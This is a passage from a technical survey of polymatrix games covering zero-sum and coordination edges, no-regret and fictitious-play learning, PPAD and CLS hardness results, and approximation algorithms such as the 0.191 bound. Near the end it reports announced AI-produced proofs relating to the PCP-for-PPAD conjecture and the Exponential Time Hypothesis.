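2. If $i$ plays a fixed strategy $a$ instead, the expected payoff is $U_{ia}(\hat{x})$, because in a polymatrix game it does not matter whether the neighbours' choices are linked.
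3. Since $z$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium, $w_i \ge U_{ia}(\hat{x})$ for every $a$. So $(\hat{x}, w)$ satisfies the constraints of the linear program and has the value zero. It is a solution, and $\hat{x}$ is an equilibrium.

### Averages of no-regret play

The collapse of correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria matters because simple learning rules produce correlated equilibria. Suppose the players repeat the game for $T$ rounds. A player's regret is the total payoff that the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the player's own total payoff. A learning rule is no-regret if regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the other players do. Multiplicative weights is a standard example. After each round, the player multiplies the probability of each strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with that strategy's payoff in the round, then rescales the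 probabilities to sum to 1. The player's regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

If every player's regret is small, a randomly chosen round of play gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, so its marginals, the players' average strategies, should form an approximate equilibrium. Cai and Daskalakis show that if each of $n$ players has regret at most $g$ after $T$ rounds, the average strategies $\bar{x}$ form an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than $ng/T$ by deviating.

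1. By linearity, the average payoff that strategy $a$ would have earned player $i$ over the $T$ rounds is $U_{ia}(\bar{x})$.
2. Player $i$'s actual average payoff is therefore at least $\max_a U_{ia}(\bar{x}) - g/T$.
3. The actual payoffs add up to zero in every round. Adding up over the players gives $\sum_i \max_a U_{ia}(\bar{x}) \le ng/T$.
4. The left side is the total that players could gain by switching alone from $\bar{x}$. None of these gains is negative, so each is at most $ng/T$.

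If ten players each have regret of at most $2\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, their average strategies after 40,000 rounds form an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many rounds. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs or even that the game is zero-sum.

The players' average strategies converge, but the strategies they use from round to round may not. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that under a broad family of learning rules, these strategies keep returning close to where they started.

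### Two-player properties that fail

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and the equilibrium strategies are those that maximize the player's worst-case payoff. Equilibria are also exchangeable: if the players pick strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues use two small games to show that all of these properties can fail with three players.

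The first game is a chain a–b–c. Player a can only show heads, while b and c choose heads or tails. Player a wins 1 from b if they match and loses 1 to b otherwise, and b wins or loses 1 against c by the same rule. If b shows heads with probability $p$ and c with probability $q$, the best-response payoffs in the linear program are $2p - 1$ for a, $2 - 2q$ for b and $|2p - 1|$ for c. The equilibria are the pairs $(p, q)$ for which these payoffs sum to zero, namely those with $q = 1$ and $p \le 1/2$.

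When b always shows tails, the payoffs are (−1, 0, 1). When b tosses a fair coin, they are (0, 0, 0). Player b is indifferent between all these equilibria, but b's choice determines how much a loses to c. A fair coin toss guarantees c the most, but c does not use it in any equilibrium. If c tossed a fair coin, b would always show tails to beat a, and c would then do better with heads. Cai and Daskalakis note that such examples depend on ties, and that without ties each player's equilibrium payoff is unique.

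The second game is a triangle of matching pennies. Player a wants to match b, b wants to match c, and c wants to match a, and in each pair the other player wants to differ. If all three play heads, each wins 1 and loses 1 for a total of 0, and switching would also give 0, so this is an equilibrium. All three playing tails is an equilibrium too. But combining strategies from the two equilibria doesn't always give another. If a plays tails while b and c play heads, c loses 2 and would win 2 by switching to tails.

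A player in this triangle is indifferent only when the other two show heads with equal probability. The equilibria are exactly the profiles in which all three players show heads with the same probability, which can take any value. Players in a network may therefore have to agree on which equilibrium to play, whereas the players of a two-player zero-sum game can each compute an equilibrium strategy separately.

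### Best-response dynamics still cycles

The triangle has pure equilibria, but best-response dynamics reaches them only if it starts there. From (T, H, H), listing a, b and c in order, play runs

(T,H,H) → (T,H,T) → (H,H,T) → (H,T,T) → (H,T,H) → (T,T,H) → (T,H,H)

At each profile in the loop, one player gets −2 and can gain 4 by switching, another gets 2, and the third gets 0 whether or not it switches. No improving move leads out of the loop, so the game is not even weakly acyclic.

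Over the loop, every player shows heads half the time, and these averages form an equilibrium. Best-response dynamics does not guarantee this, because it is not a no-regret rule. Suppose Ana wins 3 from Ben when both show heads, wins 1 when both show tails, and loses 1 when they differ. Best responses cycle through the same four profiles as in ordinary matching pennies, so both players again show heads half the time, but in the only equilibrium each shows heads with probability 1/3. Ana averages 0.5 per profile over the loop, and would have averaged 1 by always showing heads against the same moves by Ben.

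### Games played over changing states

In a Markov game, play moves among several states, each with its own payoffs, and the players' choices affect which state comes next. Suppose each state is a zero-sum polymatrix game and play lasts a fixed number of rounds. The last round is an ordinary zero-sum polymatrix game. In the round before, each player adds the payoff they expect from the next state. If this combined game is still pairwise, we can solve it with the same linear program and continue backwards to the first round.

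Park and colleagues found the exact conditions under which a Markov game keeps the pairwise structure. With more than two players, either no player's action affects the next state, or chance picks one player, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and only that player's action affects the next state. Any player who might be picked must also be a neighbour of all the others. Under these conditions, the marginals of a coarse correlated equilibrium at each state form a Nash equilibrium.

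Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, proved the same collapse when a single player controls the next state, possibly a different player in each state. They also show that the collapse can fail when two players jointly control the next state. In their example, two players can each take a reward of 1/20, but if both take it in the first round, they move to a state where each loses 1/2. A third player with no choices to make balances the payoffs. A mediator who always tells exactly one of the two to take the reward gives each an expected payoff of 1/20. If they toss separate coins instead, both sometimes take it, and each has an expected payoff of −13/160. Never taking it would give 0, so the marginals are not an equilibrium.

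If play goes on indefinitely and later payoffs count for less, we might want each player's strategy to depend only on the current state and not on the round. Park and colleagues proved that even approximate coarse correlated equilibria of this kind are PPAD-hard to find, unless the network is a star. Their proof lets control of the next state alternate between players. *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) shows that if one player controls the next state throughout and the collapse holds, a gradient-based learning method finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves that without the collapse, the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players, one of whom controls every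 transition.

When the number of rounds is fixed, players can also learn an equilibrium without solving a separate program for each state. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, gives a method in which all players update their strategies at once, with a small bonus for randomising. The strategies themselves, not just their averages, form an approximate equilibrium after a number of updates roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Each player must know the payoffs, the transition rules and everyone's current strategies.

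## Polymatrix games with mixed or unrestricted edges

Any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. If an outcome gives the players payoffs $a$ and $b$, the common-interest part gives each of them $(a+b)/2$, and the zero-sum part gives the first player $(a-b)/2$ and the second $(b-a)/2$. Serna's prisoner's dilemma splits as follows.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
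|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first informs | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Only the second informs | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| Both inform | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Best responses lead to a pure equilibrium when every edge in a network is common-interest, and linear programming finds a mixed equilibrium quickly when every edge is zero-sum. Neither guarantee holds when a network contains both kinds of edge. Cai and Daskalakis observe that if two players could share two edges, one of each kind, every polymatrix game would be such a network. A mixed equilibrium still exists by Nash's theorem, but finding one may be hard.

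### PPAD and CLS

Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 through a search problem called End-of-the-Line. The input is two short programs that describe a directed graph on $2^n$ points by computing each point's neighbours. Each point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, so the graph consists of paths, loops and isolated points. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist because every path has two ends, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps.

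PPAD contains every search problem that translates quickly into End-of-the-Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-the-Line also translates quickly into it. Howson's method for polymatrix games resembles End-of-the-Line because it follows a path until it ends at an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an exact mixed equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete, even if every player has only two strategies.

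Many recent proofs start from another PPAD-complete problem, which Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Pure-Circuit*. An instance is a circuit of logic gates that may feed back into itself, and the task is to assign a value to every wire so that each gate is satisfied. This is sometimes impossible using only 0 and 1. In a ring of three NOT gates, for example, each wire would have to differ from the one before. A wire may therefore also take the value ⊥, for "undetermined". A NOT gate with an undetermined input accepts any output.

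If the circuit had only ordinary logic gates, setting every wire to ⊥ would satisfy all of them. Pure-Circuit therefore includes a PURIFY gate, which copies an input of 0 or 1 to its two outputs. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

The class CLS ("continuous local search") contains problems that are guaranteed a solution by both a fixed-point argument and a local search argument. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced it in 2011, and John Fearnley, Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani later proved that it contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. For example, CLS includes the problem of finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops. Such a point is a fixed point of the descent step, and the function's value falls on the way to it. Cryptographic results suggest that the hardest problems in CLS have no fast algorithm.

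### Coordination and zero-sum edges together

If each pair of players can share only one edge, a network of coordination and zero-sum edges cannot directly reproduce every polymatrix game. Cai and Daskalakis overcome this limit by replacing each player with two twins and a checker. The checker plays zero-sum games with both twins, designed to make them play the same mixed strategy.

Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities with which the first and second twin play strategy 0. The checker gains $2M(p-p')$ by playing 0 instead of 1. When the checker plays 0, strategy 0 gives the first twin $M$ less than strategy 1 does, and gives the second twin $M$ more. When the checker plays 1, these differences reverse. $M$ is larger than anything a twin could gain elsewhere by switching strategy.

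Suppose $p > p'$ in an equilibrium. The checker then chooses 0, so the first twin never plays 0. That makes $p = 0$, which contradicts $p > p'$. The same argument rules out $p < p'$, so the twins use the same mixed strategy in every equilibrium.

Now take two players, Ana and Ben, whose edge game pays them $x$ and $y$ in some outcome. Four edges between their twins replace it:

1. Ana's first twin and Ben's first twin play a coordination game that pays each $(x+y)/2$. Their second twins play the same game.
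2. Ana's first twin and Ben's second twin play a zero-sum game that pays hers $(x-y)/2$ and his the negative of that. Ana's second twin and Ben's first twin do the same.

Because Ben's twins use the same mixed strategy, each of Ana's twins expects the payoff $(x+y)/2 + (x-y)/2 = x$ that Ana would get in the original game. Each of Ben's expects $y$. The checker changes the two twins' incentives by equal and opposite amounts, so its influence cancels when we add those incentives. The twins' shared mixed strategy is therefore a best response in the original game too.

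Finding a mixed equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete when edges may be either coordination or zero-sum. If we put all first twins in the construction in one group, all second twins in another and all checkers in a third, every edge within a group is a coordination edge and every edge between groups is zero-sum. The problem is thus as hard with three such groups as in a general polymatrix game.

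### Zero-sum edges with different scales

A strictly competitive game becomes zero-sum once we multiply each player's payoffs by a suitable positive factor and add a constant, so on its own it is as easy to solve as a zero-sum game.

In a network, the factors on different edges may conflict, as they did for weighted potentials. If we can give each player a single weight that fits all their edges, dividing each player's payoffs by their weight makes every edge constant-sum, and the linear program applies. Such weights always exist when the network is a tree.

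Strictly competitive edges can add up to a coordination game when they need conflicting scaling factors to become zero-sum. Suppose Ana and Ben share two edges, and let $A$ be a payoff table. On the first edge, Ana receives $2A$ and Ben receives $-A$. On the second, she receives $-A$ and he receives $2A$. Both games are strictly competitive, but each player's total payoff is $A$. Cai and Daskalakis use this idea, with twins and checkers in place of the double edge, to prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when every edge is strictly competitive.

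### Two teams

The three-group result left open whether two groups are easier. Suppose the players form teams X and Y, with coordination edges between teammates and zero-sum edges between opponents. Then there is a single function $U$ that rises by the mover's gain when a member of Y changes strategy and falls by the mover's gain when a member of X does. If either team's strategies are fixed, the other team plays an exact potential game.

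| Edges within teams | Finding a mixed equilibrium | Error at which hardness is proved |
|---|---|---|
| In neither team | Fast | – |
| In one team only | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| In both teams | PPAD-complete | Polynomially small |

If there are no edges within either team, every edge is zero-sum and the linear program applies (Bernasconi, Castiglioni et al., 2025, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*).

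Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, proved the result for games where only one team, X, has internal edges. Each member of Y then plays only against members of X, so their best response depends only on what X does. Substituting these best responses into $U$ leaves X with a single function to minimize, so the problem lies in CLS. The paper also gives a gradient method whose running time grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the allowed error $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

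The hardness proof starts from the CLS-complete problem of finding a stationary point of a quadratic polynomial on the cube $[0,1]^n$, where each variable is a player's probability. The polynomial can contain squares like $x_i^2$, but payoffs in a polymatrix game cannot, because nobody plays against themselves. An opponent who acts like the checker can force two teammates to use the same probability, so that the product of their probabilities replaces the square.

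When both teams have internal edges, substituting best responses no longer works, because the best responses of Y's members also depend on each other. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (June 2026) that the problem is then PPAD-complete. Their reduction builds on Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni's work on finding points that are stationary for both a minimiser and a maximiser of the same function.

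1. Take two PPAD-hard problems. One is a Pure-Circuit instance. The other is a linear variational inequality, which asks for a point in a cube where a given linear force cannot push it any further within the cube.
2. For each wire of the circuit, let X control a block of variables $x$ and Y a block $y$. The squared distance between the blocks encodes the wire's value. Since squares are not available, each block has a copy, and $(x-y)(x'-y')$ replaces $(x-y)^2$. A copy gadget keeps the copies close to the originals.
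3. Add players who act as gates. For a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 0, the player has three options. Two of them test whether an input is on, and the third switches the output on. The third is best only when both inputs are off.
4. Every approximate equilibrium now solves one of the two problems. Either all the gates pass on their signals correctly, which solves the circuit, or some gate fails, and the failure reveals a solution to the variational inequality.

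At this stage, some terms of $U$ multiply the choices of three players, so the game is not yet polymatrix. Anagnostides and colleagues write each such product as a combination of cubes of sums, for example

$$6xyz = (x+y+z)^3 - (x+y)^3 - (x+z)^3 - (y+z)^3 + x^3 + y^3 + z^3.$$

The function x³ curves upwards when x is positive, so the maximum of its tangent lines at many points approximates it closely. An extra player chooses which tangent to use, and this choice multiplies a linear expression in the other players' probabilities, so every term now involves only two players. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) independently proves that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard for quadratic functions with one minimiser and one maximiser.

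Anagnostides and colleagues also use the lawyers from the zero-sum case to compress the game into two players against two. Finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-complete, but the complexity for a fixed error such as 0.01 is still open with only four players.

### When every edge is a coordination edge

If all players are allies, a pure equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PLS-complete. A mixed equilibrium may be easier to find. In the cut game, for example, every player choosing a side by a fair coin toss is an equilibrium, because each player then expects half the total weight of their edges on either side. This generally fails once players also have individual preferences for one side.

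Finding a mixed equilibrium of a coordination-only network is in PPAD. It is also in PLS, because finding a pure equilibrium is in PLS and every pure equilibrium is a mixed one. The problem is therefore in CLS. Cai and Daskalakis left open in 2011 whether a fast algorithm exists. With two strategies per player, the task is to find a point in $[0,1]^n$ where no change to a single coordinate increases a given quadratic polynomial with no squared terms.

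Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani's proof that finding stationary points of quadratic polynomials is CLS-complete does not settle the complexity of coordination-only networks. Hollender and colleagues point out that the polynomials in that proof contain squared variables, which coordination edges cannot produce. Players with opposing interests could be used to remove the squares, but a coordination-only network has no such players.

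The tangent-line method does not help either. A coordination-only network is easy to solve to within a polynomially small error, because each worthwhile move raises the potential by at least that amount, so any hardness must come from exponentially small errors. Anagnostides and colleagues note that their approximation cannot be applied directly at that precision. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein showed earlier that common-interest games are CLS-complete when payoffs are sums over groups of up to five players, but their result does not cover games whose payoffs are sums over pairs only.

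### How large an error stays hard

When edges are unrestricted, an exact mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete to find, but an approximate one might be enough in practice. Comparing errors requires a common scale. The usual convention rescales each player's payoffs so that their highest possible total is 1 and their lowest is 0. If player $i$'s total ranges from $L_i$ to $U_i$ and $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, every edge payoff $z$ becomes

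$$\frac{z - L_i/d_i}{U_i - L_i}.$$

In the three-player messaging game, each player's total ranges from 0 to 4, so a normalised error of 0.1 means a player could gain 0.4 by switching.

Rubinstein proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that finding an approximate equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete for some constant error, even if the graph is bipartite and each player has two strategies and three neighbours. He did not calculate the constant, which would be extremely small, so a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of 0.001 remained possible. For two-player games, by contrast, an algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta finds an approximate equilibrium for any constant error in quasi-polynomial time.

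Deligkas and colleagues obtained much larger constants by turning Pure-Circuit into a polymatrix game. Each wire becomes a player with strategies 0 and 1, and a player who randomises stands for ⊥. Only the gate's output players earn anything from its edges. For a NOT gate, the output player gets 1 for differing from the input player. For a PURIFY gate with input $u$ and outputs $v$ and $w$, the payoffs are:

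| Input $u$ plays | $v$ gets for matching | $w$ gets for matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Every player gets a payoff of 0 from a mismatch. If $u$ plays 1 at least half the time, strategy 1 gives $v$ a payoff of at least 1/2 and strategy 0 gives at most 1/6. If $u$ plays 1 at most half the time, strategy 0 gives $w$ a payoff of at least 1/2 and strategy 1 gives at most 1/6. So however $u$ randomises, at least one output player has a strategy that is better than their other one by at least 1/3.

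In a well-supported approximate equilibrium, every strategy a player uses has a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\varepsilon < 1/3$, at least one output player must therefore use a single strategy, as the PURIFY gate requires. This makes finding such an equilibrium PPAD-hard for every $\varepsilon < 1/3$, even with two strategies per player.

An ordinary approximate equilibrium limits only a player's average loss, so a player may use a very bad strategy as long as they use it rarely. Deligkas and colleagues therefore read a player as 0 or 1 if they put almost all their probability on that strategy. The gates must tolerate the remaining probability, which lowers the constant. They proved that finding an ordinary approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every

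$$\varepsilon < 2\sqrt{73} - 17 \approx 0.088,$$

again with two strategies and at most three neighbours per player.

*Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi, 2026) extends the hardness to markets by encoding two-strategy polymatrix games as competition between firms that supply several markets. Achieving an error of 1/20, which is below 0.088, is hard in the polymatrix game, so achieving some constant error is hard in the market game. With common concave demand curves and convex quadratic costs, the problem is hard when demand is a polynomial of degree four and four firms share a market, but easy for any number of firms when demand is cubic.

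### An algorithm with an error of 0.191

When each player has two strategies, a simple algorithm by Deligkas and colleagues finds a well-supported equilibrium with an error of 1/3, which matches their lower bound. The algorithm looks for a player who has a strategy within 1/3 of the best whatever the others do, fixes that player on that strategy and updates the others' payoffs. It repeats this until it finds no such player. The remaining players then play each of their strategies with probability 1/2.

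A remaining player's advantage from playing strategy 1 instead of strategy 0 is linear in the others' probabilities and lies between −1 and 1. Since the algorithm did not fix the player, this advantage can be above 1/3 or below −1/3, depending on what the others play. When the others toss coins, it is the average of its highest and lowest values, which is at most $(1 - 1/3)/2 = 1/3$ in size, so the coin tosses are good enough.

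The same method achieves 1/5 for an ordinary approximate equilibrium. With a threshold of 1/5, the advantage is at most $(1 - 1/5)/2 = 2/5$. A player who tosses a coin uses the worse strategy only half the time, so loses at most 1/5.

In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos reduced this error to about 0.191 in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*. Their method uses circuits of logic gates, but it amounts to the following procedure, where $p$ is a number between 0 and 1/2.

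1. Start with every player unmarked. An unmarked player may turn out to play strategy 1 with any probability from $p$ to $1-p$.
2. If strategy 1 is better for some player throughout the range that the others may still use, mark that player "high". A high player will play 1 with probability $1-p$. If strategy 0 is at least as good throughout, mark the player "low", with probability $p$ of playing 1.
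3. Repeat until no new marks appear. Each mark only narrows the range of possible play, so no earlier mark becomes wrong, and there are at most as many marks as players.
4. Let every player who is still unmarked toss a fair coin.

Checking step 2 takes little time because the advantage is linear and so reaches its extremes when each opponent is at one end of their range.

A marked player's preferred strategy is a best response to the final profile. The player uses the other strategy with probability $p$ and loses at most 1 when they do, so the expected loss is at most $p$.

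For an unmarked player, let $c$ be the advantage of strategy 1 when all unmarked opponents toss coins. Let $s$ be the furthest the advantage could move from $c$ if those opponents could use any probability from 0 to 1. Normalised payoffs give $|c| + s \le 1$. Within the narrower range from $p$ to $1-p$, the advantage moves by at most $(1-2p)s$. It must still be able to reach zero or change sign, or the procedure would have marked the player. Hence

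$$|c| \le (1-2p)s \le (1-2p)(1-|c|), \qquad\text{so}\qquad |c| \le \frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}.$$

By tossing a coin, the player loses half of $|c|$, which is at most $(1-2p)/(4(1-p))$. Raising $p$ increases the bound for marked players and lowers the bound for unmarked ones. The two are equal at

$$p = \frac{3-\sqrt5}{4} \approx 0.19099.$$

The improvement over 1/5 comes from making marked players hedge. They give up a little of their own payoff, which narrows the range of situations the unmarked players might face.

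The messaging game illustrates what such an error allows. App A is better for Ana if Ben chooses it with probability above 1/3, and B is better if the probability is below 1/3. The range from 0.191 to 0.809 includes probabilities on both sides of 1/3, so the procedure marks nobody and both players toss coins. Ana's expected payoff is then 0.75, but always choosing A would raise it to 1, so her normalised loss is 0.125. The algorithm returns this profile although the game has two pure equilibria that are easy to find. If Ana gets an extra 1 for using A, the procedure immediately marks her for A and then marks Ben for A.

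The same error is achievable in two-player Bayesian games with two actions per type, because making each type a separate player turns them into polymatrix games with two strategies per player. The table gives the known limits for polymatrix games.

| Strategies per player | Kind of approximate equilibrium | PPAD-hard | Fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Ordinary | Below 0.088 | 0.191 |
| Two | Well-supported | Below 1/3 | 1/3 |
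| Any number | Ordinary | Below 0.088 | Any error above 1/2 |
| Any number | Well-supported | Below 1/3 | Only the trivial error of 1 |

For ordinary equilibria with two strategies, nobody knows whether errors between 0.088 and 0.191 are achievable quickly.

The difficulty also depends on the shape of the network. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022) notes that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete even on trees if every player has 20 strategies. Approximation on trees is easier. For any fixed error, an algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, so this approximation problem is unlikely to be PPAD-hard.

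### Satisfying most of the players

In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain much by changing strategy. An algorithm could instead satisfy most players and leave some who could gain a lot. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give such an algorithm for polymatrix games in which at most two others influence each player and the number of strategies is fixed. In large games, it leaves at least about three quarters of the players unable to gain by changing strategy.

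The algorithm sets aside at most about a quarter of the players so that, among the rest, mutual influence, whether direct or indirect, occurs only within small groups. It orders these groups so that each depends only on earlier groups, then solves them one at a time by exhaustive search. Only the players it set aside may be unsatisfied.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that the problem stays hard even if a small enough fraction of players may be unsatisfied. Their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns circuits whose wires carry numbers between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, as stated in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), there are positive constants $\tau$ and $\gamma$ for which it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the gates to within an error of $\tau$. The name refers to the PCP theorem,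 which gives similar hardness results for problems such as satisfying as many logical clauses as possible.

*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the conjecture is equivalent to PPAD-hardness of Pure-Circuit when some constant fraction of gates may fail. In the polymatrix game built from Pure-Circuit, each player is the output of exactly one gate, so a player who uses a strategy not within $\varepsilon$ of their best can make only that gate fail. Therefore, if the conjecture holds, then for any $\varepsilon < 1/3$ it is PPAD-hard to find a profile in which all but some small constant fraction of players use only strategies within $\varepsilon$ of their best. For the games that Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos's algorithm covers, the excepted fraction cannot exceed a quarter unless every problem in PPAD is easy.

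On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had written a proof of the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof among the theoretical computer science results of that release. The proof covers the original version of the conjecture, which also requires the translation from End-of-the-Line to be quasilinear, meaning it makes the problem only slightly longer. The two papers cited above for the conjecture, also from October 2026, still treat it as an assumption.

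PPAD-hardness only suggests that the polymatrix problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. A quasilinear translation from End-of-the-Line also implies that the problem takes nearly exponential time if End-of-the-Line takes exponential time. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) describes how to obtain such a translation from earlier work when every player must be nearly satisfied. The proof that OpenAI announced would extend it to the case where a small fraction of players may be unsatisfied.

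These lower bounds depend on the assumption about End-of-the-Line. A fast enough algorithm for logical satisfiability would refute that assumption, because it could also be used to find the end of a path. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported that OpenAI announced in October that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that satisfiability problems with three alternatives per clause take exponential time. PPAD-hardness does not depend on either assumption.

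## Simultaneous moves, noisy choices and learning rules

The guarantee that best-response dynamics stops in a potential game depends on players moving one at a time. Each move then raises the potential because no one else changes strategy at the same time. Two moves that would each raise the potential alone can lower it or leave it unchanged when made together.

### When everyone moves at once

Suppose Ana is on app A and Ben is on app B, and both revise in every round. Each switches to the app the other was using, so they keep swapping forever, although they would end up on the same app if only one of them switched. If each instead revises independently with probability 1/2 in each round, exactly one of them switches with probability 1/2, and play stops after two rounds on average.

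In any two-player game, simultaneous play consists of two interleaved runs of alternating play, because each player's choice depends only on the other's choice in the previous round. One run contains Ana's choices in even rounds and Ben's in odd rounds, and the other contains the remaining choices. In a potential game without ties, each run settles at a pure equilibrium. If the two equilibria differ, the players alternate forever between two profiles, in each of which Ana plays her strategy from one equilibrium and Ben plays his from the other.

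Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) proved in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that, in two-player potential games with random payoffs and enough strategies, simultaneous play enters such a loop within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%. In their simulations with three or more players, simultaneous play usually reached a pure equilibrium.

Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos found in 1980 that simultaneous updating in a network ends either at a fixed profile or in a loop of two profiles, provided each player has two strategies and any two players influence each other equally. The following argument shows why, and it works for any number of strategies as long as every edge game has an exact potential and no player is ever indifferent.

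1. Make two copies of every player, one for even rounds and one for odd rounds. For each edge between $i$ and $j$, join $i$'s even copy to $j$'s odd copy and $i$'s odd copy to $j$'s even copy, and put the original edge game on both new edges.
2. Let the odd copies respond to the even copies, then the even copies to the odd ones, and so on. This reproduces simultaneous play in the original network.
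3. No two even copies share an edge, so it makes no difference whether they move together or one after another. The same holds for the odd copies. Play in the doubled network is therefore ordinary best-response dynamics.
4. The doubled network has an exact potential, so play stops. From then on each copy keeps its strategy, which means that each original player either keeps one strategy or alternates between two.

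This argument needs pairwise payoffs, and a potential alone is not enough. Suppose three players choose 0 or 1 and always receive the same payoff as each other:

| Profile | 000 | 100 | 110 | 101 | 111 | 011 | 010 | 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each player | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

At 000 every player would gain by switching alone, so all three switch and play moves to 111. At 111 only player 1 gains by switching, so play moves to 011. At 011 players 2 and 3 would each gain by switching alone, so both switch and play returns to 000, completing a cycle of three profiles. If the players moved one at a time, they would always end at 010 or 001.

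Equal influence between players also matters. In the ring where each player copies the player before it, a single 1 among 0s moves one place every round and never disappears.

How long simultaneous play takes to settle depends on the weights. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) studies players who choose an option only if few enough of their neighbours do, with every neighbour counting equally. With $n$ players and $m$ links, play settles within $8m - 2n$ rounds, or 2,200 rounds for 100 players and 300 links. For similar games in which players follow their neighbours, *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (2012) gives a bound of $n$ rounds if the network is a tree or a ring of even length. With unequal weights, *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating* (Goles and Martinez, 1989) constructs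 networks that take at least $2^{n/3}$ rounds, which is more than a million for 60 players.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, players respond to the frequencies of past choices. This gets Ana and Ben out of their loop. After one round in which they choose different apps and a second in which they swap, each has seen the other use both apps equally often. App A is the better response to those frequencies, so both choose it in the third round and keep choosing it.

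If both apps had a payoff of 1, Ana and Ben would be indifferent after the second round, and an unlucky tie-break could send them back to A and B. If this happened every two rounds, the frequencies of their choices would approach one half for each app, which is a mixed equilibrium, but they would never meet. When theorists say that fictitious play converges, they mean that these frequencies converge, and actual play may look quite different.

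Monderer and Shapley proved that fictitious play converges in weighted potential games. Berger (2004), in *Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property*, extended this to two-player ordinal potential games without ties, for continuous-time fictitious play. Julia Robinson proved convergence in two-player zero-sum games in 1951, and Ewerhart and Valkanova (2019), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, extended her theorem to all zero-sum polymatrix games.

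The proof is short in continuous time. Each player is currently using the fixed strategy that would have earned the most so far, so the total that the best fixed strategy would have earned grows at the rate of the player's current payoff. The current payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of these totals over all players stays constant. Dividing this sum by the elapsed time $t$ gives the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone from the past frequencies, so this combined gain falls in proportion to $1/t$.

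This last step, like the proof for no-regret learning, relies on pairwise payoffs. Ewerhart and Valkanova show that convergence can fail without them by adding a third player to Shapley's ring game to make it zero-sum.

Convergence also holds if players weight past rounds unequally. Park and colleagues require only that the weight given to the newest round shrinks to zero as play continues, but slowly enough that these weights add up to infinity.

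When play proceeds in separate rounds, players overshoot before they switch, and convergence can be much slower. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that in two-player zero-sum games the possible gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). With $m$ strategies per player and ties broken in the least helpful way, the gain may shrink only in proportion to $t^{-1/m}$. When $m = 10$, halving the gain takes 1,024 times as many rounds, instead of four times as many at Karlin's rate.

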